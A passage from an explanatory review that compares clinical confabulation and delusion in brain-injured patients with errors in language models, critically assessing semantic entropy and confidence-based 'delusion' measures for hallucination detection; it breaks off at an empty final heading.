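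The same patients often have false ideas about the present and the future. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient who gave false answers about the personal past, the current time and place, and personal plans, but not about general knowledge. Dalla Barba takes this as evidence that confabulation is a disorder of a person's sense of their own past, present and future, and not of memory alone. The pattern fits this view, but Nahum and colleagues point out that researchers who favour explanations based on time have not proposed specific experiments to test them.

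### Seeing the same pictures again

Schnider's group did design such an experiment. It works as follows.

1. The patient sees 120 pictures one at a time, for two seconds each. Eight of the pictures come up six times and the other 72 come up once, which makes 40 repeats. The patient says whether each picture has already appeared.
2. An hour later, the patient sees the same set of pictures again. This time, eight different pictures are the ones that repeat.
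3. The examiner tells the patient to forget the first run and to say "yes" only when a picture has already appeared in the second.

In the first run, the patient can simply say "yes" to anything familiar. In the second, every picture is familiar, so the patient has to sense whether the familiarity comes from a few minutes ago or from an hour ago. Schnider and colleagues measured how much worse patients became at this:

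confusion score = (false alarms₂ / hits₂) − (false alarms₁ / hits₁)

A hit is a repeat that the patient recognises, and a false alarm is a "yes" to a picture that has not yet appeared in that run. A patient who had 36 hits in each run, with 2 false alarms in the first and 20 in the second, would score 20/36 − 2/36 = 0.5.

Five of the six spontaneous confabulators were available for the test, and all five scored higher than every other patient and every healthy person. The score did not predict how many wrong words patients added to a list. The sample was small, but the complete lack of overlap is impressive. Nahum and colleagues later found a large difference too, with ten spontaneous confabulators averaging 0.52 and the other patients 0.18.

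Schnider and Ptak checked whether a high score could mean that new pictures make too weak an impression to compete with old ones. They ran the test four times in one session, with breaks of one, five and 30 minutes. Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed* reports that they compared six spontaneous confabulators with 12 other amnesic patients. The confabulators recognised about as many repeats as the other patients, although weak impressions should have made them recognise fewer. Unlike the other patients, they had steeply rising false alarms from run to run. Schnider concluded that these patients fail to suppress memories that come to mind but have nothing to do with the present. He later called the missing process reality filtering.

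The filter seems to work very early. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) reports recordings of electrical brain activity in healthy people doing a similar task. Their response to familiar pictures appearing for the first time in the current run differed from all other responses after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Signs of recognition came only after 400 to 600 milliseconds. If the brain sorts a memory as current or not current before the person recognises it, a patient whose filter has failed would have no reason to doubt the result.

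Schnider attributes the filter to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobes. In monkeys, damage there makes it hard to give up a choice that no longer brings a reward. Nahum and colleagues tested patients for a similar problem by having them predict which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. The disk occasionally moved to the other face. When the face they chose had no disk, spontaneous confabulators chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the other patients. This resembles their behaviour on the ward, where they keep expecting a meeting or a hungry child however often it fails to appear.

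The strongest evidence against this account comes from *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring* (Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice, 2010). Three spontaneous confabulators did Schnider and Ptak's task and confused the pictures, as the earlier patients had. But in a different task, about when they had come across something, old memories did not intrude into the present. They also tended to mistake imagined events for real ones, unlike patients with the same kind of aneurysm who didn't confabulate. Turner and colleagues argue that confusion about time can't explain this and that the patients have a broader problem identifying the source of their memories.

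Schnider's account may explain the imagined events. On his view, the filter also marks fantasies as unreal, and without it the brain stores a passing thought as if it had happened. That would explain why some patients remember events they have only talked about. But it makes his account harder to distinguish from Johnson's, and three patients are too few to decide between them.

### How language models compare

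Patients who confabulate usually do so about their own lives. In Nahum and colleagues' study, the 19 patients who took the questionnaire gave an average of 6.1 false answers about personal events and their present situation, and 0.8 about facts. Only five of them gave any false answers about facts. *Confabulations in alcoholic Korsakoff patients*, a study of 42 people, also found the most confabulation in personal memory. But the errors that people call confabulation in language models are mostly about facts, such as capital cities and book titles.

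De Boer and colleagues point out that a model's "memory gap" also differs from a patient's, because the model has not lost the memory of an event. Either its training data lacked the information or its parameters failed to encode it. They don't count an error as confabulation if the model learned a false claim from its training data, since it is then misinformed. That distinction is reasonable, but the two kinds of error can look identical to someone who reads only the answer.

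Researchers can trace nearly all spontaneous confabulations to real events or habits in the patient's life. A language model has no such past, but some of its errors do involve real material in the wrong place, such as Whisper's subtitle credits and the outdated answer that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. The Olympics answer is a little like the mother's mistake, since both describe the present as it used to be. But the model never received the newer information, and a recent news article in the prompt would probably correct it. The mother had decades of evidence that her children had grown up, and she got upset when staff told her so.

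Acting on a false memory is the main sign of spontaneous confabulation in patients, because people sometimes say things they don't believe. It would be a poor sign in a language model, because whether a model acts on an error depends on its tools and not on the kind of error. A chatbot that can only write text never acts on its errors, but if a developer connects the same model to a calendar and an email account, it might invite people to a meeting that doesn't exist.

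Patients' lack of doubt is more informative. One patient in Bern was convinced he was in Bordeaux. He admitted that the view from the window didn't look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" Language models also state false things without any sign of doubt. They do so much less often when the prompt allows "I don't know", but nothing that simple works on patients who confabulate spontaneously.

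Most patients get better, however. Schnider followed eight spontaneous confabulators, and seven stopped confabulating, some within weeks and others after as long as a year. Their scores on the picture task returned to normal as they recovered, and no other test of memory or planning tracked their progress as reliably. He advises staff not to keep correcting patients who are still confabulating. For example, it is easier for a mother to accept that her baby has already eaten than that the baby is over 30. This would be bad advice for users of a language model. A model's errors also don't fade with time if its parameters stay fixed, so its developers have to retrain it or change the system around it.

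Provoked confabulation is a much closer match for language model errors. Someone asks a question, and the patient gives a plausible answer that goes beyond what they remember. Schnider and colleagues found that patients who added more wrong words when recalling a list also tended to recall more correct ones, with a correlation of 0.76 after a delay. They suggested that a patient who searches a poor memory more widely finds more of both. A language model that always attempts an answer makes a similar trade-off, since it gives more wrong answers but some of its guesses are right. Nahum and colleagues did not find this correlation in their patients, so the trade-off is less certain in people than Schnider's result suggests.

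Provoked confabulation is the kind that most resembles language model errors, but it is also the kind whose causes researchers understand least. It has no specific location in the brain, healthy people do it too, and recalling wrong words from a list seems to have little to do with giving false answers to questions. Reality filtering is a much better explanation than any available for provoked confabulation, but it applies to patients who confuse their past with the present. So when an engineer calls a made-up book title a confabulation, the word correctly suggests a plausible answer given without intent to deceive, but neurology offers no known cause for the comparison. De Boer and colleagues accept something close to this, since they place the similarity mainly in observable behaviour.

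### Giving the clinical tests to a model

De Boer and colleagues compare descriptions of patients and models, which is less informative than giving both the same test. Some of the clinical tests would be easy to adapt. The questions about Princess Lolita need no changes, and they closely resemble the questions about a made-up Hong Kong bookshop that Bang and colleagues asked language models. A researcher would only have to give models and patients the same questions with the same instruction, which in Schnider's study was to answer as well as they could. Most of the amnesic patients answered none of the fake questions, so a model that answered many of them would be behaving unlike most confabulating patients.

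The questionnaire about personal life would be much less useful. A model has no childhood or weekend plans, so an invented answer might only mean that it was playing a character.

The picture task would work with words instead of pictures, but both lists would be in the prompt, where the model could look up every word, so it would test whether the model can keep two parts of a text apart. A closer equivalent would use an assistant that saves notes between conversations. The researcher could leave an old note about a meeting, add a newer one that cancels it, and see whether the assistant still prepares for the meeting. If one change to the model stopped it from acting on old notes but not from inventing a biography for Princess Lolita, and another change did the reverse, that would be a double dissociation like the one Schnider and colleagues found in patients.

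## Semantic entropy: confabulation defined as answers that change at random

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an influential definition of confabulations in language models as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, with no reference to memory. Arbitrary answers change with irrelevant details, such as the random seed, a number that determines which tokens the program picks. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may correctly answer KRAS G12C, then name a different protein variant, G12D, when asked the identical question again.

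Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these errors from three others that can look the same to a user. A model may be consistently wrong because its training data contained a misconception, produce a falsehood because training rewarded it, or fail systematically at reasoning. They believe that these errors have different mechanisms and need different treatment, so their definition is partly a claim about causes. Xia and colleagues repeat the distinction in their report on medical scans, contrasting "stochastic confabulation" with systematic hallucination. Kim and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense. They would call a wrong answer about sotorasib a semantic illusion, because the right answer sometimes appears.

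### Counting meanings instead of wordings

To measure arbitrariness, Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy. The calculation has four steps.

1. A program asks the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 1, so that the answers can vary.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a second language model judges with the question in view. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.
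3. It estimates the probability of each group. The standard version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group, adjusts them for length, and scales the totals so that they sum to 1. A discrete version, for models that don't reveal their token probabilities, simply uses each group's share of the answers.
4. It computes the entropy of those probabilities, where *C*ᵢ is a group of answers:

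semantic entropy = −Σᵢ *P*(*C*ᵢ) ln *P*(*C*ᵢ)

The grouping matters because a model can word one answer in many ways. An ordinary entropy calculation counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outputs, so a model would look uncertain when only its phrasing varies.

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it names one city four times, a second three times, a third twice and a fourth once. In the discrete version of semantic entropy, these four groups of answers contribute 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total of 1.28 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.

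| Ten invented answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Sydney 4, Canberra 3, Melbourne 2, Perth 1 | 1.28 |
| Canberra 4, Sydney 3, Melbourne 2, Perth 1 | 1.28 |
| Sydney 10 | 0 |
| Canberra 10 | 0 |

The score depends only on how the answers divide, so it measures the "arbitrary" part of the definition but not the "wrong" part. Ten identical answers score 0 even if they are all false.

Arbitrariness also depends on the sampling temperature. Near zero, the model in the table's first row would look perfectly consistent, even though it was the same model. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring variation at temperature 1. They judge the model's accuracy on a separate answer sampled at 0.1.

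### Detection scores in 2024

The main experiments used six open models, now long out of date: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. The models answered 400 questions from each of five collections, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and elementary mathematics. Farquhar and colleagues left out the background passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few mistakes with them. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

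The table gives each method's average AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Showing the model its own answers and asking whether the main one is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. It also needs no labelled examples, whereas the trained classifier did worse on kinds of questions it had not seen in training.

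These scores measure detection of wrong answers of every kind, because nobody labelled which errors were confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a major kind of error, because semantic entropy did better than methods that can also detect consistent errors. This is weak evidence, since the other methods may just have been poor detectors.

Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that rewrites a sentence of a biography may write about the person's family one time and their profession the next, even if it would answer questions about either consistently. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with little online coverage, then split the biographies into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. A program turned each claim into six questions, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The entropy of the answers and the original claim,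 averaged across the questions, detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true. If GPT-4 replied more than half the time that the information was unavailable, the program assigned that question the maximum entropy, because repeating that reply could otherwise have produced a low entropy.

Part of this success follows from arithmetic. If a question has only one right answer, at most one group can be right, so an answer drawn from the 4, 3, 2 and 1 split is right at most 40% of the time. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that when a question has only one right answer and entropy is high, the model must give that answer a low probability. Low entropy does not guarantee that the right answer has a high probability, because all the answers could agree on a falsehood. The paper shows that this should be uncommon if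 the model is accurate on average. The prediction test therefore depends mostly on whether the model's consistent answers to the questions being tested are usually right.

### Deciding which answers agree

A program can apply the definition without human annotators, but someone still has to decide how strictly it should group answers. For example, Llama 2 70B sometimes dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. Both answers were correct, but the program put them in different groups and predicted a confabulation. Grouping this strictly makes sense only if the user needs the exact day.

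Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that this kind of step-by-step grouping is sensitive to the order of the answers and to mistaken judgements about meaning. They let an answer belong partly to several groups and report more stable estimates.

Ten answers can also miss some of the possible meanings. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that this makes both versions of semantic entropy too low, and that estimating the number of possible meanings can correct the bias.

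Different grouping methods can give very different results. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions. All ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions when Liu grouped answers by shared pairs of words, and for 79% when Liu grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Two teams could use the same data and disagree about whether the answers to many questions vary at all, so semantic entropy is reliable only if they first agree on the grouping method.

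### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time, as its inventors acknowledged. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that didn't. Their way of sorting the errors nearly guarantees the low scores, since a repeated error has an entropy of about zero. More informatively, they found that larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. Semantic entropy may therefore detect a smaller share of the errors in larger models.

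Training can also make answers more uniform. Liu compared Qwen3-14B before and after its training as an assistant and found that the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group rose from 1.0% to 28.5%. The effect varied a lot between models. The share was 5.5% for an assistant version of Llama and 1.0% for one of Mistral. In a model for which Liu tested each training stage separately, most of the increase came from preference training, a common stage in which the model learns from pairs of replies to favour the one that people prefer.

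This is a problem for the idea that confabulations share a cause. Preference training presumably teaches a model few new facts. If a model lacked a fact both before and after training, it could go from giving varied wrong answers to giving the same wrong one each time. By the 2024 definition, its errors would stop being confabulations even though the model still lacked the fact.

Liu also reports that semantic entropy did about as well as guessing, scoring about 0.51, on 200 of the questions. But the questions came from TruthfulQA, which was designed around common misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues had explicitly excluded errors learned from misconceptions, so the result is weak evidence of how well semantic entropy detects the errors they meant it to detect.

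*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detectors on seven datasets, using newer models and more ordinary tasks, and the results were also discouraging. The table shows three of the detectors with GPT-5.4. The second gives partial credit for similarity between answers instead of sorting them into groups, and the third uses token probabilities from all the sampled answers.

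| Task | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Financial summaries | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Questions requiring several facts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Questions on long regulatory filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

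Depending on the collection, between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had only one group of answers, so their semantic entropy was zero. Correcting for unseen meanings changed GPT-5.4's scores by no more than 0.025.

The grouping method may have caused some of this. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by embeddings rather than entailment, and two summaries that differ in one figure can have very similar embeddings. On the financial summaries and the cheques, the graded method did much better with the same answers, so those answers must have differed in ways the grouping hid. On reading comprehension it helped only a little. The collections were also small, at 30 to 200 examples each. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the 2024 scores carry over to current models, but it doesn't show how well the original method would do on them.

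Other successors measure uncertainty inside the model. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the raw token scores that the model later converts into probabilities. Liu reports that this raised AUROC by 13% in cases where all the answers had one meaning. Semantic entropy probes estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal state, so the model doesn't have to answer ten times. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as an alternative that needs less computation. A probe that estimated semantic entropy perfectly would still miss repeated errors, as semantic entropy itself does.

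### When varied answers are true

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method detects errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but they tested whether varied answers tend to be wrong, not why they vary. Even their sotorasib example doesn't clearly show missing knowledge, since the model sometimes gives the right answer. The model may be picking at random between two plausible variants, or it may have stored the fact but retrieve it unreliably.

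Answers can also vary when a question has several true answers. Tomov and colleagues use the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", to which heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers. If a model gives each answer a third of the time, its semantic entropy is 1.10 nats. If a model is asked which hormone is lacking in type 1 diabetes and answers insulin, cortisol and dopamine a third of the time each, the entropy is also 1.10 nats, but two-thirds of the answers are wrong.

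To measure what entropy misses, Tomov and colleagues compare the model's probabilities *p* with a reference distribution *p*\*, which represents how often each true answer ought to appear:

error in the model's beliefs = Σᵢ *p*\*ᵢ ln(*p*\*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

They estimated *p*\* by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. For the fire triangle, the shares are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen, so the error is about 0.004. For the diabetes question, *p*\* is 1 for insulin, and the error is 1.10. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation based only on *p* can reliably separate such cases, because the error could be zero or large for any set of answer probabilities.

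They then tested six versions of three models. On trivia questions with one answer, semantic entropy correctly identified which of two questions had the larger error 73% to 91% of the time. On two collections of questions that often had several answers, this fell to 52–59% and 57–67%, where guessing would score 50%. The scores fell partly because their standard is strict. A model that always answered "heat" would never be wrong about the fire triangle, but it would have a very large error by this measure because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. The proof doesn't depend on the Wikipedia counts, though, and it applies to any detector that uses only how often each answer appears.

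The reasons for variation also call for different remedies.

| Why the answers vary | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | The function of an obscure protein | Supply a document or decline to answer |
| The model recalls the fact unreliably | The capital of Australia, if Canberra appears three times in ten | Let the model reason first |
| The question is ambiguous | "Who won the final?" | Ask the user which final |
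| Several answers are true | A component of the fire triangle | List all of them |
| Some answers give more detail | The date of BSkyB's launch | Group the answers less strictly |

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't separate a model's ignorance from variation among the true answers. Their main remedy is for the model to decline to answer when semantic entropy is high. That makes sense for the first row, but for the fire triangle the model would withhold an answer that was correct every time. High semantic entropy is a useful warning on questions with one short answer, but a developer still has to find out why the answers vary before choosing a remedy.

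### Do confabulating patients answer at random?

For the term "confabulation", Farquhar and colleagues cite a history of the concept by the psychiatrist German Berrios. A later review, *Confabulations (I)* (Berrios, McKenna and colleagues, 2011), offers a working definition of confabulations as false memories that result from a problem with retrieval. The patient is unaware of confabulating and believes the memory. This definition does not require the story to change from one telling to the next.

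Many patients' stories don't change easily. If the man in Bern who insisted he was in Bordeaux named the same city every time, his answers would have had a semantic entropy near zero. His false belief would then not count as a confabulation under the 2024 definition, although clinicians consider it a typical example.

Some patients do change their answers. Thompson, a patient of Oliver Sacks, took Sacks for five different people within moments. According to *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, fantastic confabulations can contradict themselves, while those that arise in ordinary conversation tend to be coherent. But clinicians don't use such variation to decide whether a statement is a confabulation.

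A patient's answers may vary without being arbitrary. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a 61-year-old man who entered hospital in the early 2000s and said that the year was 1976 and that he was 42. He named the president of the United States as Richard Nixon on one occasion and Jimmy Carter on another. Both men were president in the 1970s, the period to which most of his other answers belonged. One answer of each gives a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats, but the entropy would have been the same if he had named two people from unrelated periods.

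## Confident errors that resist correction, labelled delusions

Semantic entropy cannot detect a wrong answer that a model repeats every time. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in its correct answers, and they call every other wrong answer a hallucination. Clinical delusions persist despite contrary evidence, so if these errors are comparable, models should keep making them even when the prompt contains evidence against them.

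*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) traces delusions that people develop while talking to chatbots. These differ from model errors labelled delusions because a person holds the false belief.

### Five measures of confidence

Xu and colleagues used questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. They tested open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. The models answered without documents, and the researchers measured confidence in five ways:

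- **Token probability** is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give about 0.62.
- **Consistency** is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, sampled at a temperature of 0.7.
- **P(True)** comes from a separate prompt that contains the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The measure is the probability of the word "True".
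- **Percentage with the answer** is a figure that the model writes next to its answer.
- **Percentage afterwards** is a figure that the model writes when a later prompt asks how confident it is.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on TriviaQA that count as delusions by each measure.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 20.8 | 23.4 | 31.7 | 32.2 |
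| Consistency | 32.1 | 41.9 | 17.1 | 53.2 |
| P(True) | 48.6 | 71.9 | 42.5 | 77.8 |
| Percentage with the answer | 77.8 | 29.8 | 91.8 | 38.8 |
| Percentage afterwards | 76.7 | 28.1 | 92.0 | 67.9 |

Delusions make up from a fifth to more than three-quarters of the smaller Qwen model's errors, depending on how confidence is measured. The effect of model size also depends on the measure. The larger Qwen model has a higher share of delusions than the smaller one by P(True), but a much lower share by either stated percentage. The label is therefore reliable only if everyone uses the same measure.

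The threshold causes some of this. Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers and states 100% confidence in 90 of them and 50% in the other ten. Its average confidence in them is 95%, so every wrong answer stated at 100% counts as a delusion, even though the model nearly always states 100%. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one test.

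Xu and colleagues also tried replacing each confidence score with its rank. This keeps the answers in the same order, but it cut the smaller Qwen model's share of delusions, as measured by P(True), from 48.6% to 19.2%. They describe the confidence behind a delusion as abnormally high, yet many correct answers must also score above the average for correct answers. A cutoff at that average would also divide answers into two groups even if confidence varied smoothly.

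Averaging several measures also lowered the share of errors labelled delusions. For the larger Qwen model, combining P(True) with consistency reduced it from 71.9% to 33.5%. Xu and colleagues say that this helps to reduce delusions, but it only relabelled some errors and left the model's answers and error rate unchanged.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning first. In the 8B model, answers with a higher token probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but less likely to be correct when it was on.

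### Asking models to refuse or reconsider

Xu and colleagues tested in three ways whether models hold on to delusions more than to other errors. First they wrote prompts that encouraged the model, with varying strength, to reply "I don't know" when unsure. Then they trained models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the correct answer where the model had been right and "I don't know" where it had been wrong. The share of "I don't know" examples ranged from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then refused to answer TriviaQA questions.

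| Method | Delusions refused | Other errors refused | All questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 4.3% | 18.8% | 6.8% |
| Prompt that produced the most refusals | 40.3% | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| Training with 10% "I don't know" | 21.7% | 43.9% | 16.6% |
| Training with 50% "I don't know" | 72.7% | 91.3% | 56.9% |

The study's text contradicts itself about refusals. It reports that models refuse delusions less often than other errors whatever the prompt, but then that the refusal rate for delusions "consistently surpasses" the rate for other errors across Qwen models of different sizes. The second statement is almost certainly a slip, because the study concludes in the next sentence that models are less likely to reject delusions, and the detailed figures for Qwen2.5 7B support that conclusion. On Natural Questions, with the prompt that allows "I don't know",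 that model refused 15.0% of its delusions and 32.2% of its other errors.

A smaller problem is that the appendix prints the same wording for the two prompts that should encourage refusal most strongly. One of the printed wordings is presumably wrong, because Llama refused 11.7% of its delusions with one prompt and 40.3% with the other. This makes it hard to say which wording works best, but it doesn't affect the comparison between delusions and other errors, which came out the same way with every prompt.

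The third test gave models their earlier answers, with instructions to look for anything misleading, incomplete or inaccurate and to write "I insist" only if they found nothing to improve. Models kept their delusions more often than their other errors.

Part of this persistence probably comes from the prompt. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city and later choose again. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first choice was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was visible. A reflection prompt that displays the earlier answer should make a model more likely to keep any answer, right or wrong. But Xu and colleagues displayed the earlier answer for delusions and other errors alike, so the display can't explain the difference between them.

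### Confidence may be the whole explanation

A simpler explanation for the difference is that models change confident answers less often than unconfident ones. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports this for arguments over several rounds. When models kept an answer through every round, their stated confidence in it had stayed high, and lower initial confidence predicted that they would change their answer. If the same is true of correct answers, "delusion" adds nothing to "confident and wrong".

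This is especially likely when the measure is a percentage that the model states. Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then asked them in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". For four models tested without reasoning, verbal ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with a median AUROC gap of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median gap was only 0.02. A stated percentage is thus largely a measure of whether the model will stand by its answer, so finding that models stand by delusions defined by such percentages shows very little.

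Comparing delusions with correct answers of equal confidence would settle the matter. Xu and colleagues compared delusions only with less confident errors, but their refusal figures allow a rough estimate of how often Llama refused questions it had originally answered correctly. After training with 10% "I don't know" examples, Llama refused 21.7% of the questions that had produced delusions. If the last column of the table covers every test question, it probably refused fewer than a tenth of the questions it had answered correctly. With 50%, it refused 72.7% of the questions that had produced delusions and, on the same assumption, a little under half of those it had got right.

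By definition, Llama's confidence in each delusion was higher than its average confidence in correct answers, but it gave up the delusions more readily than the correct answers. The training was meant to have this effect, but the strongest prompt produced a smaller difference in the same direction without any training. So these errors seem to be, if anything, less firmly held than correct answers, whereas psychiatric patients hold their delusions with extraordinary conviction.

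### Evidence against the answer

None of these three tests gives the model evidence against its answer, so none tests the feature that separates a clinical delusion from an ordinary mistake. Xu and colleagues came closer when they tried retrieval as a remedy, putting 20 relevant passages into the prompt with each TriviaQA question.

They also tried what they call debating, although the models only voted. Other models answered the same question, and the program discarded an answer if too few of them agreed with it. The table shows how much each remedy reduced the number of errors. In these results, delusions are defined by token probability, and the vote required at least one other model to agree with an answer.

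| Model | Delusions, retrieval | Other errors, retrieval | Delusions, voting | Other errors, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −64.7% | −67.9% | −41.0% | −64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −67.8% | −69.3% | −57.5% | −74.8% |
| Mistral 7B | −71.8% | −55.1% | −65.9% | −76.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not tested | not tested | −29.6% | −72.3% |

Retrieval cut delusions about as much as it cut other errors in two models, and more in the third. This is strong evidence against the analogy with clinical delusions, which by definition persist when someone supplies the facts.

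The test has two weaknesses. Xu and colleagues counted delusions again after adding the passages but did not track individual errors, so a confident error that became a hesitant one would count as a success. The prompt also left out the model's earlier answer, so the experiment was more like informing people before they answer than contradicting them afterwards. A better test of resistance to correction would show the model its wrong answer alongside a passage that refutes it.

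Kumaran and colleagues did contradict models after they had answered, although with advice and not with documents. The second prompt gave the choice of another (fictitious) model and its accuracy. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the only alternative. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

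so it should keep its answer. The models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, in a way that departed from this rule. People with delusions have the opposite problem, since they give contrary evidence too little weight. The experiment covered answers of all kinds, however, and confident errors might behave differently.

Voting is the one remedy that affects delusions differently from other errors. About 59% of Llama's delusions remained after a vote, compared with 35% of its other errors. For most of the delusions, then, at least one other model had given the same confident wrong answer. Voting also reduced the share of questions that Llama answered correctly, from 69.3% to 58.8% when one other model had to agree, and to 31.1% when three did.

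Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between models. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This is a stricter standard than a single matching vote, and the second model was much larger. They used the lack of overlap to improve detection, since a second model can help detect confident errors that it doesn't share. They trained one classifier on the internal state of the model that had answered and another on the internal state of a second model reading the same answer. For repeated errors by Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87.

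### Errors learned from false sources

Models may share confident errors because they learned the same falsehoods. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of false training data with questions about made-up entities, so that earlier knowledge could not interfere. They created false answers by altering the correct ones, then varied the proportion of false examples and how consistent those examples were with one another.

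More false examples led to more delusions, and the increase was steepest when the false examples all gave the same wrong answer. When they gave many different wrong answers, delusions rose more slowly or fell. This is good evidence that false examples cause these errors, because the researchers produced the errors by changing the training data. But a model that has learned a falsehood from examples that all agree is misinformed, and "delusion" is a misleading name for its error.

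An invented disease shows the difference outside the laboratory. In 2024, a team at the University of Gothenburg led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström made up a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and darkened skin around them. The team posted two papers about it with obvious clues that they were fake, including an acknowledgement of a professor at Starfleet Academy. Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless described the disease as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini gave blue light as its cause.

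Xu and colleagues would classify such an answer as a delusion if the model's confidence in it were high enough. But people made the same mistake when they cited one of the fake papers in a peer-reviewed article, which the journal later retracted. Nobody would diagnose them as deluded, because they had relied on a bad source. Several chatbots also began to give corrected answers after *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026, whereas a clinical delusion would have persisted.

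The usual remedies could make this kind of error worse. A search for bixonimania might put the fake papers into the prompt, and a vote among models that had all learned from those papers would wrongly confirm that the disease exists. The remedy is to correct or remove the source, or to add a better one.

False sources don't explain every confident error. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on 30,271 questions with only correct answers, it still produced 206 delusions. On average, each delusion matched the answer to 27 similar questions in the training data. For example, if 27 questions about similar animals give a lifespan of 12 years, a model may confidently give the same lifespan for another animal that lives for 14.

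Xu and colleagues then removed the training questions that closely resembled the delusions or had the same answers. The error rate fell from 6.8% to 3.8%, and the share of errors that were delusions fell from 9.9% to 3.8%. They do not report removing the same number of questions at random for comparison, so the similarity may not explain the whole drop. Longer training also reduced delusions. It should help a model tell similar facts apart, but it would be a poor remedy for false training data because the model would learn the falsehoods more thoroughly. The label "delusion" therefore covers errors with at least two causes, which need different treatment.

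### Confident errors by models that have the right answer

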